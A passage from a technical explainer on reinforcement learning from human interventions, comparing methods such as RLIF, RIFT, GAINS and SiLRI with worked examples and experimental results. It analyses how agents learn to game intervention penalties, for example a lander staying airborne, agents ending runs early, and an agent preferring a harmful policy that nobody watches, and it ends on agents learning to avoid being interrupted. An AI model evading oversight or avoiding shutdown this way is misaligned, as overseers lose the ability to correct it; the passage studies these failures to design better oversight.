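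Σ [μ₂(s,a) − μ₁(s,a)]² / (1 − γ),

which is positive because the two differ somewhere. Since the interventions are the same for both policies, no amount of further training on them would reveal the mistake. The missing information has to come from outside.

RLIF has no stated rule for choosing between policies that avoid interventions equally well, but its implementation favours some of them. The algorithm Luo and colleagues used gives a bonus for random behaviour, and the recorded runs in its buffer steer it towards certain states. If those runs are good, the resulting policy may also be good, which would fit the hopper results.

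### A lander that stays in the air

Pronovost and colleagues observed the problem in Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which the agent fires thrusters to land a small craft on a pad. They recorded a skilled policy, looked for regions of the state space that it never entered, and had a program intervene whenever the agent entered one. One rule concerned vertical speed. The skilled policy never triggered these interventions, so a perfect landing was possible without them.

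RLIF learned to avoid the interventions by keeping away from the ground. Different training runs also produced quite different behaviour under the same rule, as one would expect if each ended up on a different part of the face. On the half-cheetah, the RLIF agent bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

For most experiments they used a graded overseer instead, which intervened when

Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s,a) > B.

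The overseer tolerates any action that is at most B worse than the best one. The settings B = 1, 3 and 5 were labelled highly informative, medium and low after seeing how well RLIF did with each. Losses add up over a run, so a policy that stays within the threshold at every step can still lose up to B/(1 − γ) in discounted return. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 for B = 1 and 500 for B = 5. A landing counts as a success at 200 points, so at B = 5 the guarantee does not rule out a policy that never lands.

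### Staying close to an earlier policy

The remedy they propose, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), takes the missing information from the policy that the robot was already running when the human began to supervise it. Engineers rarely put an untrained robot in front of a safety driver. They usually have a *prior policy* π₀ from demonstrations or simulation, which is imperfect but does roughly the right thing. RIFT maximises the expected value of

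Σ_t γ^t [ r_t − ω · D(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)) ],

where r_t is −1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] over the actions that π chooses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours actions that π₀ would rarely take. With ω = 0 the objective is RLIF's.

The best policy for this objective has the form

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp[Q(s,a)/ω],

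where Q counts future interventions and future departures from π₀. If two actions have equally good prospects, they keep the odds that the prior gave them.

On the map with waiting, suppose the prior goes to N 60% of the time, goes to L₁ 30% and waits 10%, and the overseer objects only to L₁. With ω = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the new policy goes to N 84% of the time, goes to L₁ 6% and still waits 10%. Lowering ω to 0.1 practically eliminates L₁ and raises N to about 90%. For any ω above 0, the prior still favours N over waiting, but at ω = 0 the objective treats the two as equally good.

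RIFT does not require the reward that the prior policy was trained on. It builds on *residual Q-learning*, which computes the new policy from only the prior's action probabilities and the added penalty. The prior can therefore be trained purely by imitating a person, without a reward.

Pronovost and colleagues also ask which interventions should help. They measure how far the current policy π̂ is from the expert's policy π* by the divergence between them in the states the expert visits. A slight penalty on interventions reduces this distance, to a first approximation, if

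Σ φ(s,a) [μ_π̂(s,a) − μ_π*(s,a)] > 0.

By the formula for N(π), this means that the current policy triggers more interventions than the expert's policy would. The human does not have to object to every mistake, or even see the actions, as long as the human objects more often to the agent than they would to the expert. This result applies only to one small step and does not guarantee that repeated steps lead to the expert's policy.

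In the Lunar Lander experiments, the team made prior policies of varying quality by imitating demonstrations, and trained for 2.5 million steps. RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF across the priors and thresholds tested, and its advantage was largest when the interventions were least informative. In the baseline runs for the noise and delay tests, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time, against 62% and 66% for RLIF in two sets of runs. When interventions were based on regions of the state space, RIFT landed where RLIF stayed in the air. RIFT still crashed sometimes under rules that concerned only horizontal motion, because hitting the ground did not trigger an intervention under those rules.

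The best value of ω was higher when interventions were less informative, which makes sense because the prior is then more useful. Any value within a factor of about ten of the best did nearly as well. The usual setting of 0.001 has a larger effect than its size suggests, because the program replaced the divergence with a squared distance from the prior's action, and the setting amounts to 0.2 times that distance. Moving one control 0.5 away from the prior's action then adds a penalty of 0.05 per step, so twenty such steps are penalised about as much as one intervention.

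### When the prior adds nothing

RIFT depends on the prior containing information that the interventions do not. To test this, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy from scratch on the intervention penalty alone. It succeeded about half the time, similar to one of the imitation-based priors that had worked well. Starting from the penalty-trained prior, RIFT did not do meaningfully better than RLIF.

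The two priors had similar success rates, so skill alone does not make a prior useful. A policy trained to avoid interventions is an arbitrary choice among policies that avoid them equally well, and staying close to it only preserves that choice. A prior trained on demonstrations reflects what the demonstrator was trying to do, including things the overseer would never object to.

With a randomly initialised prior, even ω = 0.001 gave a worse result than no prior at all. At ω = 100 the agent kept its prior policy and did not improve. A designer therefore has to know where the prior came from. A prior from an earlier round of RLIF would look competent in testing but add little to the next round.

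### Whether a stop ends the episode

The Lunar Lander overseer acts like an emergency stop. When it intervenes, the run is over, and the learning program has to record what that means for the future. If it records a *termination*, the critic's target for the last transition is −1, because no reward can follow the end of an episode. If it records a *truncation*, the target is

−1 + γV(s′),

where V(s′) is the estimated value of carrying on from the state in which the human stopped the run. Truncation treats the stop as an interruption in data collection and assumes that the task would otherwise have continued.

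Pronovost and colleagues found that this choice can matter more than the penalty. They fine-tuned the agent with a penalty of zero, which should have left its prior policy unchanged. But when the program recorded interventions as terminations, the agent still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. They explain that an agent stopped early loses all later reward, and that this loss outweighs everything else in the objective.

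The divergence is zero for the prior policy and can only lower the return of any other, so it cannot be the later reward in question. With an exact divergence, the prior would remain optimal however many runs the human ended. However, the program used an approximation to the prior and a bonus for randomness with an automatically adjusted weight. If these leave even a small positive reward at each step, ending a run early loses the remaining rewards, so staying in the air earns more.

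RLIF can have the same error. Luo and colleagues' theory uses rewards of 1 and 0 instead of 0 and −1. Runs never end in that theory, so the change is harmless because it adds the same 1/(1 − γ) to every return. In a task that ends, the change favours slow policies. On the two-route map with no objections, the short route would collect 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the long route 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44, so the agent would take the long route for reasons unrelated to the task or the overseer.

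With rewards of 0 and −1, termination has the opposite fault and penalises interventions too little. For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and a policy would provoke an intervention every 20 steps if it could carry on. Under truncation, the transition before an intervention has a value of about −5.5, which includes the discounted penalties for later interventions, but under termination its value is only −1 because the agent avoids those penalties by being stopped.

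Truncation also keeps the transitions of the original task, which residual Q-learning requires. For the purposes of learning, it turns stop oversight back into label-only oversight, which suits a robot that will later run without a supervisor. SAILR instead ends the episode, so that the agent loses its future task reward when it needs rescuing. The drawback of truncation is that V(s′) has to be estimated. If the human stops every run that reaches s′, the buffer contains no data on what comes next, and the critic has to extrapolate from similar states.

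## False alarms, missed interventions and delay

The overseer on the two-route map has mostly objected to the same moves every time. Real supervisors are less consistent and may miss a mistake because they glanced away, or grab the controls out of nervousness when nothing is wrong. We assume for now that these errors are random, with probabilities that depend only on whether the agent's action was good or bad.

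### How errors change the expected penalty

The optimal policy depends on expected rewards, so under label-only oversight it is enough to work out the average penalty. Let m be the probability that the human misses a bad action, and f the probability that the human objects to a good one. A bad action then has an expected penalty of (1 − m)c and a good one fc. The difference between them is

(1 − m)c − fc = (1 − m − f)c.

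If the human judges every action correctly with probability β, both error rates are 1 − β, and the expected penalty for a bad action exceeds that for a good one by (2β − 1)c. At β = 0.95, the value Luo and colleagues suggest for their simulated expert, the difference is 0.9c. At β = 0.5, the human objects at random and the difference is zero. Below 0.5, good actions have the larger expected penalty, which is why Luo and colleagues assume in their proof that β exceeds 0.5.

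Missed interventions alone reduce the expected penalty from c to (1 − m)c, where m is the miss rate. This does not change the optimal policy when the penalty is the whole reward, but it can when there is also a task reward. In the hospital corridor example, a penalty of 2 outweighs the short route's advantage of 1.71. If the staff miss more than 14.5% of the robot's passages, the expected penalty drops below 1.71 and the robot goes back to using the corridor. A designer who knows m can compensate by dividing c by 1 − m.

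Noisy labels also require more data. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) analyse a version of Q-learning that corrects for randomly flipped rewards. They prove an upper limit on the number of samples it needs, which is proportional to 1/(1 − m − f)². When the two error rates are equal, this factor is 1.2 at β = 0.95, 2.8 at β = 0.8 and 100 at β = 0.55.

### False alarms as a charge per step

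False alarms also penalise good behaviour. Let B(π) be the expected discounted number of bad actions under a policy π. In a task that never ends, the expected total penalty is

fc/(1 − γ) + (1 − m − f)c · B(π).

The first term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect their ranking. But in a run of T steps it becomes fc(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which grows with T. The agent in effect loses fc on each step and can avoid further losses by ending the run.

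Suppose the agent on the two-route map can also leave immediately from S, ending the run with a reward of 6. The overseer has no real objection to any action, but it raises a false alarm with probability f at every step. Let c = 10.

| Choice | Steps | Expected return | f = 0.05 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 1 | 6 − 10f | 5.50 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Short route | 2 | 9 − 19f | 8.05 | 5.20 | 1.40 |
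| Long route | 4 | 7.29 − 34.39f | 5.57 | 0.41 | −6.47 |

The exit gives the robot a higher return than the short route when f, the share of steps with false alarms, is above one third, and a higher return than the long route when f is above 5.3%. The second threshold matters in the hospital, where the staff object to N for good reason and the robot should take the long route. False alarms on 6% of steps would be enough to make it leave instead.

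A smaller penalty reduces the problem. The exit beats the short route only if fc is above 3.33, which never happens at c = 3. But a smaller penalty doesn't help when the penalty is the whole reward. The exit then returns −fc and the short route −1.9fc, so the agent prefers the exit at any positive f, however small c is.

Stop oversight lowers the limit on the false-alarm rate f, because an agent stopped by a false alarm on the way to N also loses the reward at G. With c = 10, the short route returns 9(1 − f)² − 10f, and the exit is better once f exceeds 18%. Even without a penalty, the risk of being stopped makes the exit better once f exceeds one third.

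The charge does not always have this effect in practice. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, β was about 0.95, so the expert objected to roughly 5% of acceptable actions. The walker could in principle have avoided this charge by falling over, but it learned to walk. One likely reason is that the expert took over when the walker acted badly, which made it harder for the walker to end a run early.

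### Correcting for known error rates

Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward with a corrected one whose average equals the true reward. For an intervention penalty c, a false-alarm rate f and a missed-intervention rate m, the program adds fc/(1 − m − f) to the reward on every step without an intervention and subtracts (1 − f)c/(1 − m − f) on every step with one.

With c = 10 and both error rates at 0.1, the correction adds 1.25 to the reward when an action is not flagged and subtracts 11.25 when it is. A good action then averages 0.9 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 11.25 = 0, and a bad one averages 0.1 × 1.25 − 0.9 × 11.25 = −10. This removes the average penalty that false alarms put on each good action and restores the full penalty for bad ones. The correction works when the overseer only labels actions, but it cannot restore the rest of an episode ended by a false alarm.

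The program has to know the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them from repeated observations of the same state and action, which requires the true reward to be deterministic. A poor estimate introduces a new distortion. For example, if the overseer never errs but the program assumes error rates of 0.1, the agent gains 1.25 on every step the overseer doesn't object to. If the agent can wait at S, its best policy is then to wait there forever, because waiting returns 12.5 and the long route returns only 11.59.

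In their experiments, the correction raised the average score of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on five Atari games by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. The errors were simulated and affected the games' own rewards.

### Noisy stops in Lunar Lander

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost and colleagues added both kinds of error to stop oversight in Lunar Lander. They compared RLIF, which learns from the penalty alone, with RIFT, which also keeps the agent close to an earlier policy. A trained policy replaced the human throughout, so the results don't directly measure how real people err. The table gives the success rates after training, without supervision.

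| Error probability | RLIF, false alarms | RIFT, false alarms | RLIF, missed | RIFT, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The probabilities for the two kinds of error are on different scales. For missed interventions, the probability applies to each step on which the overseer should have intervened. For false alarms, it is the chance of at least one false alarm in a run as long as a typical successful landing. If such a run takes 200 steps, a false-alarm probability of 0.9 means a false alarm on only 1.1% of steps.

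RIFT tolerated missed interventions very well. One reason is that a fault lasting 20 steps gives the overseer 20 chances to notice it. At a miss rate of 0.9 per step, the overseer catches 88% of such faults, but at 0.99 it catches only 18%. Missed interventions also shrink the expected penalty relative to ω, the weight on staying close to the earlier policy. A miss rate of 0.99 has the same effect as raising ω from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent mostly keeps to the earlier policy, which already has some ability to land.

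False alarms harmed RIFT's performance more because they end the run. At a false-alarm probability of 0.9, about nine in ten good landings end early, so the agent gets little data about the last part of the descent. At 0.99, RIFT no longer had a clear advantage over RLIF. RLIF's results varied too much between runs to show a steady trend, with 95% confidence intervals from ±0.14 to ±0.25.

### Interventions at random moments

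Luo and colleagues tested the extreme case of a simulated expert that took over at random. Such an expert is as likely to interrupt a good action as a bad one, so m + f = 1 and the penalty carries no information about the agent's actions. The table compares RLIF's scores under random interventions with its scores under interventions based on the value of the agent's actions.

| Task | Expert's own score | Interventions by value | Interventions at random |
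|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 |
| Pen | about 40 | 80.9 | 34.1 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 |
| Walker | about 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 |
| Walker | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 |
| Hopper | about 40 | 108.4 | 103.9 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 |

On the walker, random interventions produced agents about as good as the expert who intervened, possibly because RLIF had become a form of imitation. The expert's steps enter the buffer with a reward of 0, while some of the agent's own steps carry a penalty, so the critic assigns higher values to the expert's actions. On the hopper, agents did much better than their weaker experts, probably because the starting buffer contained good recordings.

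An expert's judgement can also get worse without becoming random. In the walker ablation, poor judgement cut RLIF's score with the weakest expert from 102.85 to 33.55. With the strongest expert, the score fell only from 109.0 to 78.9, so good corrections made up for some of the bad judgement. This is still below the 106.5 for random interventions, which could mean that systematic errors do more harm than random ones, but the standard deviation was 50.

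### When the objection comes late

If a mistake always leads to a penalty some steps later, the delay only discounts the penalty. Delay causes difficulty when the penalty arrives in a state that the agent could also have reached without the mistake.

Suppose both routes on the map pass through a doorway D just before the goal. Without penalties, the short route now returns 8.1 and the long one 6.56. The overseer objects to N two moves late, so the penalty of 10 falls on the move from D to G. The short route then returns 0.81 × (10 − 10) = 0, so the long route is better, as the overseer intended.

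Q-learning does not learn this, because the state D does not record how the agent got there. If half of the recorded passages through D came from N, the estimate for moving from D to G settles at 5. The Q-values at S are then 4.05 for N and 3.28 for L₁, so the agent takes the route that the overseer objects to. If the agent can also exit for a reward of 6, it avoids both routes. To prevent this, the designer could add the agent's recent history to the state.

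Pronovost and colleagues measured the effect of delay in Lunar Lander by delaying each intervention by a fixed number of steps. RLIF's success rate was 0.62 without delay, between 0.27 and 0.46 with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and 0.01 with a delay of 32. RIFT's stayed at 0.99 or above throughout, including at 64 steps.

RLIF probably collapsed because the penalties fell on the wrong actions. If a run ended before a delayed intervention was due, the program placed the intervention on the last step. With a delay of 32 steps, a fault at any point in the last 32 steps therefore put the penalty on the landing. Discounting cannot explain the collapse, because with γ = 0.99 a penalty keeps 72% of its value after 32 steps.

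### How consistent people's timing is

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the timing of human interventions varies. Two operators watched 100 videos of robots failing at manipulation tasks, each video five times, and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames (a third of a second). For the less consistent operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 (over 3.3 seconds).

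On a robot that receives ten commands a second, a difference of 20 to 50 frames is about 7 to 17 steps. *Res-HIL* penalises a fixed number of steps before an intervention. At that command rate, a three-step window would often miss the mistake, and a longer one would penalise more steps that did no harm.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes the problem of delay in imitation learning, where there is no reward to subtract a penalty from. In experiments where people supervised a simulated car, the 30 steps before a takeover contained both good and bad behaviour, and labelling them all as bad worked poorly. Labelling everything outside a short window as good also failed.

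In LfDI, the supervisor rates how late each intervention was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The method uses these ratings to learn a cost for each state and action. A stretch of driving that provoked an intervention should have a higher total cost than one that did not, as long as the supervisor was at least as strict during the stretch without one. The policy then learns both to keep this cost low and to imitate the supervisor's corrections.

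On a busy four-lane highway, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of test runs with LfDI and 85% with HG-DAgger, which only imitates the corrections. A method with a fixed window failed in every run. When the team replaced the supervisors' answers with the level of lateness it had asked them to aim for, LfDI's failure rate rose to 58%. At a junction where the car had to turn left across traffic, LfDI had slightly fewer failures than HG-DAgger but completed the turn about as often.

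Late corrections are also less useful to copy. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid, using the same amount of data from a programmed expert for each level of delay. It scored 4,165 when the expert was prompt, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a high delay. A late correction shows how to recover from a large error, but the learner also needs to learn how to avoid the error.

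When a penalty marks the start of a recovery, placing it slightly late can be safer than placing it too early. *ROVE* places its penalty after the operator has adjusted to the robot's posture. An earlier penalty would count the operator's fumbling during that adjustment as part of the recovery, whereas a slightly late one leaves out some of the recovery.

### GAINS: learning the spread of returns

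GAINS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses an intervention penalty. It gives a reward of −1 for the transition just before an intervention, as in RLIF, and for a safety violation. The agent also receives 10 for completing the task and, on real robots, loses 0.05 on each ordinary step.

An ordinary critic estimates only an action's average return. GAINS estimates the whole distribution of returns, using two critics that each output 25 *quantiles*, values that divide the possible returns into equally likely ranges. GAINS discards the highest estimates when it computes the critics' targets, because critics tend to overestimate.

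During training, the program samples several actions from the policy and carries out the one with the highest average over its lower quantiles (the lowest 50% or 70%, depending on the task). The agent therefore tends to avoid actions that sometimes lead to an intervention, even if they usually go well.

This caution can give too much weight to rare false alarms. Suppose a nervous supervisor objects to N on 10% of visits, with a penalty of 10. The short route then returns 9 on 90% of trips and −1 on the rest. Its average of 8 is still better than the long route's 7.29. But the worst half of the short route's returns averages (0.1 × (−1) + 0.4 × 9)/0.5 = 7, so an agent that compares the routes by their worst halves takes the long one. GAINS uses this rule only to choose actions, and trains the policy on average returns.

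Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks: picking up a cube, opening a cabinet, arranging boxes and straightening a rope. People decided when to intervene, and trained programs supplied the corrections. GAINS succeeded 94% of the time at arranging boxes, a reported gain of 44% over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL. On the cube and cabinet tasks, a method that imitates the better recorded actions did about as well as GAINS. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and plugging in a USB stick, GAINS exceeded a 90% success rate within 35 to 60 minutes.

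In these comparisons, RLIF also received the success reward and the safety penalty. Without them, RLIF did about as well in the cabinet task for the first 3,000 steps and then deteriorated rapidly, because it had mainly learned to avoid interventions.

An ablation on the boxes suggests that only part of the gain came from modelling the spread of returns. Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and safety violations rose by 28 on average. Replacing the distribution of returns with a single average also lowered success. The largest reported fall, 30.7%, came from undoing a change to the critic's loss that helps the critic learn from the rare success reward. The team did not vary how consistent the operators were, so the experiments do not measure how much of GAINS's lead comes from handling inconsistent timing.

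### SiLRI: trusting the human state by state

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the quality of corrections rather than their timing. Its method, SiLRI, has no intervention penalty. The robot receives a reward of 10 for success and loses 0.05 on every other step, whoever is in control.

SiLRI lets the robot depart further from the human's actions in states where those actions vary more. People pick up an object in much the same way each time, but their movements vary more when hanging it on a small hook. SiLRI fits a normal distribution to the human's actions in each state s, with mean h(s) and standard deviation σ(s), and allows the squared distance between the robot's action and h(s) to be up to 6σ(s) + 0.1. The limit is 0.16 when σ is 0.01 and 1.3 when σ is 0.2.

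A separate network learns a weight λ(s), which rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls once it is within it. The actor then minimises

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − h(s)‖² ] / (λ(s) + 1).

At λ = 1, imitation and the critic's estimate have equal weight. When a robot learned to open a cabinet, the average λ soon rose above 1 and later settled at about 0.3, which gives imitation 23% of the weight. The robot therefore copied the human at first and later relied more on its own experience.

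Spread is an imperfect measure of how good the corrections are. A large spread can come from a person switching between two equally good ways of doing something, and a small one from a person making the same mistake every time.

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with real robot arms. It reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the hardest task, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, SiLRI succeeded in all 15 test trials, HG-DAgger in 53% and HIL-SERL in none. When the team moved a bin as the robot reached for its lid, SiLRI closed the lid in 93% of trials and HG-DAgger in 7%.

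The team also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one at pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per success and the unskilled one 125. After about an hour, SiLRI's success rate was around 74% averaged over the two operators, and HG-DAgger's was 63% with a wider spread. Each method had only one training run per operator, so this is weak evidence that SiLRI depends less on skill.

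Zhao and colleagues also found that stepping in at every small mistake slowed learning, so they gave operators a written procedure. The operator controls the robot completely for the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets it carry on until time runs out. The operator steps in only after the robot has gone badly off course twice in the same place, and does so at the earliest point of the deviation. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

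This procedure would not work well with an intervention penalty. The robot would receive no penalty for the first two serious deviations, but would be penalised for the same action on the third attempt. A demonstration after five failures would penalise the robot at the start of an episode, before it had done anything.

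## Overseers with systematic biases

Random errors vary between visits, and their average settles as the agent collects data. A nervous supervisor who objects every time the robot enters a safe corridor makes the same error on every visit. The average penalty for entering N stays at c however many visits the agent makes, so more data makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

Repeated observations do not expose the error either. Wang and colleagues proposed a correction for noisy rewards that estimates error rates from repeated observations of the same state and action. This supervisor gives the same answer each time, so the estimate would be zero.

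False alarms at a uniform rate also shift the optimal policy towards shorter runs, but a designer can calculate that shift from the rate alone. A systematic bias pushes the agent away from particular actions, so to calculate its effect the designer has to know which actions the overseer misjudges.

### Caution and personal strategy

On the two-route map, if an overseer always objects to N and the penalty is large enough to change the route, the robot loses 1.71 of the 9 it could have earned, or 19%.

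An overseer who is nervous about everything can do less damage than one who is nervous only about N. If the overseer also objects to L₂, the short route returns 9 − c and the long route 7.29 − 0.9c, so the short route remains better until c reaches 17.1. But if the robot can also leave from S for a reward of 6, and the overseer doesn't object to leaving, it leaves as soon as c exceeds 3.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tests a cautious overseer in Lunar Lander. Pronovost and colleagues wrote rules that called for intervention at some or all of the vertical speeds at which a skilled policy lands, so a normal landing would trigger one. RLIF, which learns only from the penalty, again stayed away from the ground. RIFT, which also keeps the agent close to an earlier policy, learned to approach the pad more slowly than either the skilled policy or the earlier one. It sometimes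 circled back for a second attempt when the first failed. The task therefore had a solution that satisfied the cautious overseer, and the earlier policy helped the agent find it.

An overseer may also favour one way of doing the task and correct the robot when it uses another valid method. For example, the map could have a second short route, through a state M, that also returns 9. An overseer who prefers M and always objects to N then makes M the only optimal route at any positive penalty, and the robot loses no return. If the route through M returned 8.5, the robot would switch to it once c exceeded 0.5, and would lose 0.5.

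Two such overseers can do more harm together than either does alone. Suppose both short routes return 9, one overseer objects to N, the other objects to M, and each supervises half of the runs. With c = 10, each short route incurs an average penalty of 5, which reduces its average return to 4. Neither overseer objects to the long route, so it still returns 7.29 and becomes optimal. Including the overseer's identity in the state would solve this, because the robot could then use M with one overseer and N with the other.

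### Judging an action against the agent's current skill

People may also judge the same action differently as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

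The team had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two episodes it behaved badly (walking straight through the green), passably (taking a detour around it) or well (taking the shortest permitted path). In the third episode every dog took the detour, so the first step of that episode was identical for all participants.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on the same step |
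|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Passable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Participants mildly praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The difference between the first row and each of the other two was statistically significant. Participants rated steps and could not take control, so the result applies to interventions only by analogy.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the *advantage function*,

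A_π(s,a) = Q_π(s,a) − V_π(s),

which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. On the original two-route map with the exit worth 6, the advantages at S are as follows.

| What the agent usually does | Exit | Go to L₁ | Go to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits | 0 | +1.29 | +3 |
| Takes the long route | −1.29 | 0 | +1.71 |
| Takes the short route | −3 | −1.71 | 0 |

Going to L₁ is good, neutral or bad depending on the agent's current policy. An overseer who objects to actions with a negative advantage would tolerate L₁ early in training and penalise it later. The penalty is then not a fixed function of the state and action, so no fixed potential can represent it. A fixed potential gives the transition from S to L₁ the same shaping term every time.

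The full advantage would make a safe reward if the overseer always compared the agent with the same policy π. Since Q_π(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the advantage is on average

r + γV_π(s′) − V_π(s),

which is the task reward plus potential-based shaping with Φ = V_π. An intervention penalty loses this property in two ways. It leaves out the positive feedback, and the policy that the overseer compares against changes as the agent learns.

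COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, uses positive feedback to raise the probability of an action directly and negative feedback to lower it, rather than treating feedback as a reward to add up over time. If the feedback equals the action's advantage under the current policy, COACH converges to a local optimum of the task return. The team used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot. An overseer who can only object gives only the negative feedback. According to the first row of the table, an agent that always exits would never receive an objection, so it would never learn about the better routes.

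The dog experiment doesn't fit the advantage model exactly, though. A dog that took the detour a third time was only repeating its habit, so its advantage was zero, yet it received the lowest average score. Participants apparently punished a lack of improvement. Research on parents suggests a similar pattern. *Parents take over less when they think their young child is learning* (Shachnai, Asaba and Hu, 2023) reports the effect its title describes, and *When Bayesians take over* presents a later model of parental intervention that includes the parent's belief about the child's chance of success. If supervisors of robots behave similarly, an agent that seems to be improving receives fewer penalties for the same mistake than one that seems stuck.

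### Uneven attention

An overseer who watches some places more often than others can produce a biased penalty, even if they judge every action they see correctly. Now suppose the overseer sometimes raises false alarms, and two policies earn the same task reward. One is harmless, but the human watches it constantly and raises a false alarm in 5% of runs. The other does harm that the task reward leaves out, and nobody watches it. With a penalty of c = 10 per intervention, the harmless policy loses 0.5 per run on average and the harmful one loses nothing, so the agent learns the harmful one, however large the harm is.

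If the human watches the harmful policy in a share w of its runs and objects each time, the policy's average penalty is 10w. The agent still prefers this policy as long as w is below 5%. Increasing the penalty per objection does not help, because the average penalties of both policies grow in proportion.

If the program records how likely the human was to be watching, it can divide each penalty by that probability. An objection in a place that the human watches 10% of the time then subtracts 100 instead of 10, and the average penalty depends only on how often the human would object if always present. Dividing by the probability makes the signal noisier, and the method fails wherever the probability is zero, so the human has to check every kind of situation at least occasionally.

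A supervisor has good reasons to concentrate on dangerous moments, but the penalty then contains no information about the agent's behaviour at other times.

### How eight people supervised a robot

Teegavarapu and colleagues measured some of these tendencies directly. Their participants, who already had experience controlling robots remotely, watched a simulated arm from two camera views while it learned pick-and-place and assembly tasks, and took over with a 3D mouse. Interventions made up about 40,000 of the 200,000 recorded steps.

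Participants tended to step in when progress stalled, which fits the low scores for the dog's repeated detour. But the paper describes them as intervening when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the study partly measured how well they followed instructions.

The corrections were often poor. The team scored an action by estimating how many steps the robot would need to reach the goal after taking it, then dividing this by the number needed after the best action, so a perfect score is 1.

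| Source of the action | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Trained reference policy | 1.00 |
| Human demonstrations | 1.91 |
| Human corrections | 3.16 |

People were therefore worse at rescuing a robot than at doing the task from the start. During 83% of interventions the robot advanced more slowly than an expert would have, and during 30.1% it ended up further from the goal. The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

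These figures depend on a value function learned from the reference policy's training, and that function may be inaccurate in the awkward positions where people take over. But *ROVE*'s experiments on a real humanoid robot also suggest that corrections can be poor. A policy that imitated the operators' interventions did worse on both tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated as the operators had.

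Corrections also differed from what the robot eventually learned. In the states where people had intervened, the final policy chose actions with values at least as high as those of the corrections. Since the humans and the final policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the gap to different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. This would be the personal-strategy bias, although a lower value could also mean that the correction was worse. Mixing strategies is a particular problem for imitation, because if half the recorded corrections approach from the left and half from the right, the single action with the smallest squared error goes down the middle.

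To simulate this behaviour, the team built a model of timing that depends on recent history. The simulated human intervenes with probability

α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

V* is the reference value function, k is the number of steps the human looks back, and δ is the smallest acceptable gain in value over those steps. The team chose one k and one δ for all tasks and participants to match held-out human data, and took α and β from the observed intervention rates.

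Under this model, a robot that reaches a state quickly may avoid a penalty that a slower robot receives for the same action in the same state. A Q-function that takes only the current state and action can learn no more than the average of the two outcomes. Adding the recent change in value to the state would let it distinguish them.

The model predicts individual interventions only modestly well, but it was good at predicting which algorithms work with people. Four participants supervised six learning methods on two tasks, and the simulated human gave the same ranking of methods by final success as the real ones. When the simulated interventions depended on the quality of the current action instead, the ranking changed, and HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections, looked better than it had with people. With random interventions, HIL-SERL looked better. A designer who tests a penalty only on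 a simulated overseer with the wrong bias may therefore choose the wrong method.

### Learning as if no interruption will happen again

One response to biased interventions is to design the learning process so that they don't affect the final policy. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and brings it indoors, which gives a reward of 0. Carrying then averages only 0.5 per attempt, so the robot learns to stay inside. The interventions changed the optimal policy even though the human was right to intervene each time and subtracted no penalty.

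Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, outside the task itself. In state s, the agent acts according to

θ_t I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) π(a|s).

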